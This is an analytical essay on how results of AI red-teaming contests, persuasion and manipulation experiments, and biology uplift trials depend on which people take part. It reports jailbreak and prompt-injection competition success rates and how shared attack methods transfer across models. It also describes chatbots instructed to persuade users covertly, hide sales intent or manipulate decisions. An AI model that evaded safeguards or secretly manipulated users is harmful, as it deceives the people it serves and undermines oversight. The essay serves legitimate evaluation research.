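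After a short introduction to red-teaming, participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They could start from ready-made templates, and many drew on discrimination they had experienced or feared. By their own ratings, 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous.

That is a 63% success rate, compared with about 2% on Crucible, but the two figures measure different things. Crucible's software checked whether a user had solved a challenge, whereas the Korean participants decided for themselves whether an answer was harmful. Each of their attempts could also be a long conversation. The experiment had no comparison group of outsiders, so we can't tell from it whether experience of discrimination made people better at getting harmful answers.

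It may have made them better at recognising such answers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If outsiders miss a real harm, adding more of them will not uncover it, and averaging everyone's ratings will dilute those of the few who see it. However, calling the insiders the "best" evaluators assumes that their judgement is right, and a judgement about stereotyping cannot be checked against a known answer the way a stolen password can.

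Taking part raised participants' distress by about one standard deviation and left them believing that others viewed their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly, and some felt empowered by helping to protect others. Five of the 20 had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though screening had already excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma. A tester who wants this kind of knowledge can't treat the people who have it as interchangeable with other red-teamers.

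### Can one person's success be copied?

One objection to relying on the best red-teamers is that hardly any users resemble them. Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to bypass its safeguards, and few of those who try are as patient as the winner of a red-teaming contest.

Contests also give attackers unusual advantages. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the conversation they were interfering with and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as a measure of how often real attacks occur. Anthropic notes that its automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to try out the instructions to find out. A company can also investigate users who keep triggering its filters and update the filters when it finds a weakness, but Anthropic left its filters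 unchanged during the demonstration.

However, less skilled attackers can still succeed if they can copy the winner's method. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which roughly 3.4% succeeded. When the researchers reused a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries. The attacks also worked on models that had not been part of the competition.

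Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks that had beaten the most robust model succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several tasks and models, and four of those families each came from a single participant. Discounting such participants as unrepresentative would have meant losing some of the competition's most useful findings.

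Copying can also change the average. In the example where 2% of people always succeed, the average success rate is 2% only while they keep their methods to themselves. If one of them publishes a method that anyone can use, the average could rise towards 100% without anybody becoming more skilled. For some models in the 2026 competition, successes began to accumulate faster around the time participants discovered widely usable attacks. OpenAI's bounty discouraged workers from sharing, so it measured what individuals could do before any methods spread.

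Some successful attacks are of little use to other people. Many attacks in the 2026 competition failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, and those that had beaten weak models seldom worked on the strongest. Other attacks may depend on skill that is hard to write down, and a developer who learns of a method may be able to block it before many people use it. One of the four participants who cleared Anthropic's public challenge had to supply parts of the last answer to get it, so that method would be little help to somebody who didn't already know the answer.

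A tester can therefore measure how far the best red-teamer's result applies to everyone else. The tester could give the successful method to people with no red-teaming experience, ask them to use it on new questions, and count how many succeed.

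## How do persuasion results depend on the persuaders and the audience?

A persuasion experiment has two pools of evaluators: the human persuaders, whose performance the AI has to beat, and the persuadees, who determine how much anyone can change an opinion. A tester can study typical or exceptional people in either pool, so AI could out-persuade champion debaters even if months of AI persuasion barely changed the average user's mind.

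### From crowd workers to professionals

In 2019, the champion debater Harish Natarajan faced IBM's Project Debater in one of the earliest public debates between a human and an AI. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* reports that audience support for the AI's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. The audience still found the AI's speeches more enriching, by 58% to 20%.

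Much of the research that followed used weaker human opponents. In 2024 Anthropic found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments by Claude 3 Opus and those by people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* put participants in short debates against either GPT-4 or another person. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) object that human persuaders in such experiments usually had no financial reason to try hard, which can make an AI look more persuasive than it is.

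Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they had to promote, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. When the promoted answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. However, the human persuaders were ordinary online workers.

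In Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4's written messages moved opinion an average of 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale than those of professional political consultants. GPT-4 clearly outperformed the consultants only on positions associated with the American right, such as support for deportations.

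*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. The model won 51.2% of the time, so it matched the average opponent, but it ranked sixth of 21 on mean score. Each human had about five debates, so some of the five who ranked above the model may have been lucky.

### A tournament for persuasive people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough attempt to find strong human persuaders. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, persuadees rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations about policy typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell persuadees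 which kind of partner they had. They measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers first ran a four-round tournament to find talented laypeople. Over three weeks, 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations, and those who seemed most persuasive advanced. About the top tenth were invited to the main experiment, and 87 took part. The experiment used new conversations, so luck in the tournament doesn't inflate their result. But competitors averaged only about eight conversations each, so the tournament probably eliminated some people who were better than the finalists.

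The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue about and did an average of eight hours of paid research. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

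The third and fourth experiments used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers.

| Persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Conversations each | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 8 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
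| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 11 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 51 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 18 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 25 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Random laypeople could win a £10 bonus by finishing in the top 10%, while each of the other groups competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned up to about £15 per conversation, in proportion to how persuasive they were relative to the AI, and averaged £8 to £10.

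The AI moved opinion further than both random laypeople and coached debaters, but its lead over the laypeople was twice its lead over the debaters. It moved opinion nearly three times as far as a random layperson and about 1.4 times as far as a coached debater.

It is unclear how much of the difference between the groups comes from talent. Selected laypeople beat random ones by 2.5 points, but they were also paid more and had about three hours of practice. The effect of coaching is also uncertain. The leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points come from slightly different calculations. In their own experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it, but they themselves improved by only about 1 point, which could easily be luck.

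### Could one debater have beaten the AI?

A group's average doesn't show whether any member was more persuasive than the AI. Suppose a tenth of the elite debaters moved opinion by 20 points and the rest by 7. Their average would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3 points, which is what the researchers found. Yet five or six of the debaters would be far more persuasive than the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by estimating each human persuader's effect separately. They produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater has one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which is 4.0 points below the AI's 13.9 in the same two experiments.

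Those estimates are shrunk towards the group average, which can hide a rare, exceptionally good persuader, so the researchers repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the usual 5% level. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have been by chance.

That comparison is a little generous to the AI, because most people were well below its level, so fewer than 16 should have passed the test by luck. But the strongest of the three results had a 1% chance of occurring if the person only equalled the AI, and a 1% result is not surprising among 318 tests.

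The spread between debaters also suggests that no sizeable minority of them beat the AI, since such a minority would have been easy to detect. In the invented group with a few stars, debaters' true effects would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a typical spread within groups of about 0.7 points, and detected none among the uncoached debaters.

The analysis is much weaker evidence about any one person. A typical debater had 18 conversations, too few to measure an individual precisely, and the tests covered only people who took part. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Persuaders the audience already knows might also do better, since everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger.

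### An AI that types at human speed

The AI lost its lead only when it had to take about as long to reply as a debater and write about as much. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without these limits replied almost instantly with 294 words. In the second experiment, some persuadees talked to the limited AI, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

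The amount of information probably explains this difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims moved opinion further. The total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Persuadees were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether the persuadee felt the partner had made things up.

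When the AI is restricted to human speed, the choice of human standard matters again. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, but its effect was still roughly double that of random laypeople.

The restricted version of the AI is the better test of whether an AI argues better than a champion, word for word. The unrestricted version is more relevant to political campaigns, which would have no reason to slow their chatbots down. But the experiments also limited the human persuaders. Nobody could copy and paste, and the persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a real canvasser might have prepared answers ready to send.

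### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment, persuadees chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers chose that charity because the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for it. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did. But the stakes were low, and the canvassers had to work by text. Their skills might matter more in speech or face to face.

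The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted persuadees again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

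### Whose opinions move?

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the proposal and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can't move up by more than 10. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

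None of the other twelve traits the researchers examined reliably changed the AI's lead. Some people may still have been easier to persuade than others, because a trait that makes people more responsive to both humans and AI can leave the lead unchanged.

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. A campaign may care about the people who changed sides, but someone studying how to protect people from persuasion may learn more from the roughly half whom even the AI didn't convert.

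### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject someone else had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for several weeks before the treatment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary version, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

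The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Those effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month, though the 1-point effect could be zero.

One reason for the small average is that it includes many people whom the chatbot never tried to persuade. Four in ten users in the covert group had no conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage discussion of economics. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those people, its average effect on them was

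0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably a much weaker treatment than a discussion. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

Concealment also reduced persuasion in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose sponsored products 55.5% of the time when an AI promoted them openly, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand. The rate fell to 40.7% when the AI had instructions to hide its intent. The label and warning reduced persuasion only slightly, so knowing about the sales pitch gave people little protection.

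Velez and colleagues also looked for groups of users who were easier to influence. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was larger among the platform's heaviest users, but most differences between groups were similarly uncertain. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise the subject heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

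### How a small average can hide a large effect

Suppose the covert chatbot moved 5% of its users by 0.68 standard deviations, nearly twice the average effect of the open conversation, and did nothing to the rest. The average effect would be 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034, the same as the trial's result. The average would also be 0.034 if every user moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If 5% of users changed to the chatbot's side and 4% changed away from it, support would rise by 1 point.

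The trial can't easily distinguish these cases because nobody knows how a particular user would have answered without the persuasion. People change their minds for many reasons over eight weeks, so a user whose answers changed a lot might have changed them anyway. Picking out the users with the biggest changes would mostly find people who were influenced by something else or answered the survey carelessly.

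Researchers can check whether opinions are more spread out in the treated group, as they should be if only some people respond. In the 5% example, the spread of final opinions would grow by only about 1%, while chance typically makes two groups of this size differ by nearly 3%. If researchers adjust for users' earlier answers, the increase would be about 5% and much easier to detect, but they would still miss it about half the time in a trial of this size.

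Comparing subgroups is difficult for a related reason. The average effect in the trial had a standard error of 0.018. The difference between two equal halves of the sample has about twice that error, so the effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.07, twice the average effect, to be statistically significant by the usual test. The comparison also only works if researchers have measured the trait that matters. If a few people were strongly affected, they might be lonely or newly unemployed, or they might share no trait that a survey records.

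In the quiz experiment, individuals accepted between 10% and 100% of the answers Claude promoted. Each person had only ten questions, so luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual figure was 20, so people did differ, though by less than the range suggests. Some of them will also have known more of the answers than others. To isolate susceptibility, a tester could give each person dozens of topics, with AI persuasion on a random half, and then check whether the people whose views moved furthest also move furthest on a new set of topics.

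### The people missing from manipulation experiments

Experiments on manipulation come closer to measuring harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with the help of a neutral or a secretly manipulative AI. In emotional dilemmas, such as conflicts with other people, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative AI and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rates were about 60% with the manipulative AI and about a third with the neutral one.

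Those rates count decisions, so they don't show whether a few people were misled repeatedly or many people were misled once. In financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful choices. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also seemed to be at greater risk, but neither result was statistically significant.

Country may matter too. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in one of the other countries. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one region may not apply in another. However, the comparisons combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had only read information cards. People's behaviour differed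 between countries, for example in how readily they changed their views or committed money, but these comparisons don't establish that the AI's influence differed too.

The result also depended on the topic. In the financial task, people were more likely to switch sides after talking to the AI than after reading the cards, whether or not the AI was told to use manipulative tactics. In the health task, an AI with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.

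Trials like these are least informative about the people who might be easiest to harm. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who enrolled were more politically engaged than voters in general. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing. That was the right decision for the participants, but it means that even the most susceptible person in the trial had passed a screening for vulnerability.

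## How do tests of dangerous capabilities depend on who uses the model?

Tests of dangerous capabilities can miss the people most able to do harm, because a trial with a few dozen ordinary participants may not include anyone with unusual talent, training or determination. Much of the published evidence concerns biology, where researchers want to know whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon they could not make without it.

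### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who meet a stated criterion, such as having almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to one of two groups, called *arms*. One arm attempts a task with AI, and the other, the control group, attempts the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Before the trial begins, the researchers choose an *endpoint*, the result that counts as success. Uplift is the difference between the two arms on that endpoint.

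Randomly assigning participants to work with or without AI makes the groups similar, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, AI is the likely reason. But the result may not apply to people unlike the participants. A trial with students estimates how much AI helps students, and a retired chemist or a team with its own laboratory might gain more or less.

The endpoint also has to suit the participants. If most of the control group can complete a task, AI has little room to help. If almost nobody in either group can complete it, there are too few successes to compare.

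### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 novices around Boston, defined as people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

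Participants had a four-hour session in a fully equipped laboratory every weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Success meant completing all three core tasks, and participants who dropped out counted as failures. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

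Four of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI arm completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

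Forecasters also overestimated how well the novices would do. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The AI arm tended to make more partial progress. It did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because someone who gets stuck early also misses the later steps. In one core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet arm, a gap just short of statistical significance. The researchers added an analysis of all the tasks together because so few people had finished. It suggests that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a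 plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

At least one person succeeded in each arm, so an "anyone succeeded" rule would show that a few novices can complete these tasks with the internet alone, but not what AI adds.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some participants gained more from AI than others, using only the cell-growing task because successes on the other tasks were too rare. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test had higher odds of success, to a similar degree in both arms, so there was no sign that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants. Earlier experience with biology or language models didn't noticeably change the effect of AI either. The trial had difficulty measuring even the average effect, so it could easily have missed such differences.

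### Better results at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested only work done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with a technical background and programming experience were each randomly assigned to a single condition and did longer problems, usually one each.

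AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds.

The table gives scores on three sets of specialist questions. The score for AI alone is an average across models in the first row and a leading model's score in the other two.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
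|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 31% | 41% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% | 44% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 33% | 49% |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because they had ample time, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. But novices without AI scored only 10% on the pathogen test and 5% on the virology test, so ample time alone was not enough for high scores.

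The exception was a long virology problem on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so they didn't need to search for it. Uplift depends on the control group's resources as well as the model's capabilities.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference between the two trials' results. A model can supply the answer to a written question, but a novice in a laboratory still has to use unfamiliar equipment and judge what they see. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that trained scientists report a similar contrast. Progress in AI doesn't explain the difference between the trials, because both used models from about the same time.

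Laboratory work also takes longer and can fail at more points. Zhang and colleagues' longest tasks took up to 13 hours, whereas some of the laboratory tasks took days or weeks, and a mistake could mean starting again. If AI raised a novice's chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would nearly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%. The laboratory trial would probably have missed that improvement.

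Participants' skill at using AI may also have differed. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded a photograph, although models can often comment on a picture of an experiment.

A smaller laboratory trial had a result more favourable to AI assistance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology to carry out a routine bacterial experiment. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would have had at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants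 who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what AI contributed. Los Alamos notes that OpenAI provided the models.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers running such trials should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on observing how people use AI. Close observation can explain how a model helped or misled someone, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how many people it would help, which observation can't show.

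### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the weak result in the larger laboratory trial is that the novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If that is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help novices much. Another explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The task they studied began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

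Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. People who chose correctly despite the models' mistakes were probably more able or careful than the rest, and might have been better at the practical work too. Even so, nearly half the people who requested materials failed at a step that required no manual skill.

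Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. Repeating the trial with current models might show more uplift for novices, even if they were no better at using AI.

### What 77 people can't show

A trial can estimate the average effect on novices and still miss the novices who matter most. Even a random sample of 77 people has only about a 54% chance of including anyone from the top 1%.

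The sample in the Boston trial wasn't random. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a subject related to biology, so they may have been more capable than the public. They also had to be free for 20 hours a week all summer, which excludes many people who have technical jobs.

Having an exceptional person in the sample wouldn't be enough to detect the effect. If AI turned that person's failure into a success, the arm's success rate would rise by only 1.3 percentage points. If AI turned failure into success for 1% of novices and had no effect on the others, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

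Even if none of the 77 people succeeded, the test would rule out only success rates above about 4%. If each person had a 3.8% chance of success, all 77 would still fail about 5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for ruling out a rate. At a 3.8% rate, nearly 400 of every 10,000 similar people would succeed. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 people and see no successes.

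The participants' motivation also differed from an attacker's. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the programme, and the rules barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help. An attacker could do both, and could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one continuous process. The result could therefore underestimate or overestimate what a determined novice could do.

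### Trials with trained biologists

In most trials with experts, participants have produced written plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The larger gain for experts may mean that knowledge helps people use the model well, but it could be due to chance.

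Anthropic's April 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, provides more recent evidence. In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. Anthropic also had the model work without a human partner, as an agent with extra tools.

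| Who did the work | Procedures | Average critical failures | Fewest critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |

Participants did clearly better on average with the newer model than with Opus 4.6, but the best result was no better, because the best procedure still had two critical failures. The groups were so small that one unusually good biologist in the Opus 4.6 group could explain why the best result did not improve.

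Anthropic's standard for notable performance in this trial was an average below 1.8 critical failures. That standard could miss a dangerous result. If one of the 12 biologists had written a flawless procedure and the other 11 had made five critical failures each, the average would have been 4.6. That is slightly worse than the group's actual average, even though one biologist would have had a complete procedure.

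In another trial, Anthropic applied a best-evaluator standard. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and the result would have counted as notable if graders had judged even one plan credible and substantially improved by the model. No plan met that standard. But if one in ten such biologists could write a plan that did, a group of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. The trial therefore rules out only success rates above about 26%.

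A best-evaluator standard is therefore stricter in principle, but a model can easily pass it when the pool of evaluators is tiny. Anthropic partly made up for the small pool with separate tests by more than a dozen specialists. The median specialist thought the model saved meaningful time, and two biology specialists compared it to a knowledgeable colleague. No specialist gave it the top rating, which was for insights that few experts could provide. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, though with less confidence.

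None of these experts had to carry out their plans. A mid-2026 literature search found 11 trials of AI uplift in biology, and none of them measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory.

### Novices or experts?

The main argument for testing novices is that there are many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 of them. If it also had 200,000 people with biology PhDs, and they were as likely as anyone else to have this intention, the expected number among them would be 0.2. A small improvement in what novices can do might then matter more than a large improvement for experts.

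People who favour testing experts reply that some people have had both the intent to do harm and scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher was behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Supporters of expert testing also argue that experts will be able to use a new capability before novices can, because experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. They conclude that a developer that waits for evidence of novice uplift will act too late, because people with some training may have been getting dangerous help for months by the time novices succeed in a trial.

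Experts may also gain little because they can already do so much. Anthropic found that specialists could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios. The model added speed and breadth, and several specialists said it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

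Which group gains most also depends on how researchers express the gain. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 4% and experts' from 40% to 60%. Novices' chance quadruples while experts' rises by half, so a report that gives only the ratio will make novices look like the greater concern. But AI adds 20 successes per 100 experts and only 3 per 100 novices, so experts will look like the greater concern if the report gives only the difference.

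Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Organised groups can pool their members' skills, which trials of people working alone don't measure. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each group of users, instead of extrapolating from one to the others.

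Testing people with some training can also make a model's effect easier to detect. If about half the control group could complete a task, a trial with 77 people in each arm would have roughly a two-thirds chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, compared with 36% in the novice trial. Partly trained people look like the best group to test first for an early warning. This doesn't answer the argument about numbers, which depends on how many people of each kind might attempt an attack.

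The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial with novices, and its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, suggests extending the method to other skill levels. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the paper, expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder. In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, he points out that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight.

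Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, so two small groups of them may be poorly matched. One solution is to give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each person then serves as their own control, much as Zhang and colleagues' ten participants did.

### Skill at using the model

A person can know a lot of biology and still use AI badly. Righetti describes an uplift trial as measuring a combination of the most a model can do and how well participants use it. *Elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its best performance, can therefore change the result even when the model stays the same.

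Novices using AI can score lower than the model would alone. On the virology questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to them, scored 44% by itself. If they had submitted o3's answers, they would have gained about 39 points instead of 23. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so human involvement sometimes helped.

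Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but in the laboratory trial, following the models' advice often led people to the wrong materials. Deferring to the models therefore helps only when they are right, and novices have difficulty judging when they are. Practice alone may not solve this problem, since people who used AI more in the laboratory trial were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

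Software built around a model can replace some of the user's skill. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, which combines a language model with planning and design tools and helped junior researchers edit genes successfully. In Anthropic's trial, Claude Mythos Preview worked as an agent to write five procedures, which ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists using the same model. A tester who studied only the average biologist would have slightly underestimated what the model could do. The best result came from a biologist using the model, so a tester who studied only the agent would have missed it.

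In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR assigned the models at random, differences in participants' skill shouldn't favour either model on average. The pilot doesn't show how much more an expert user would have got from the same model.

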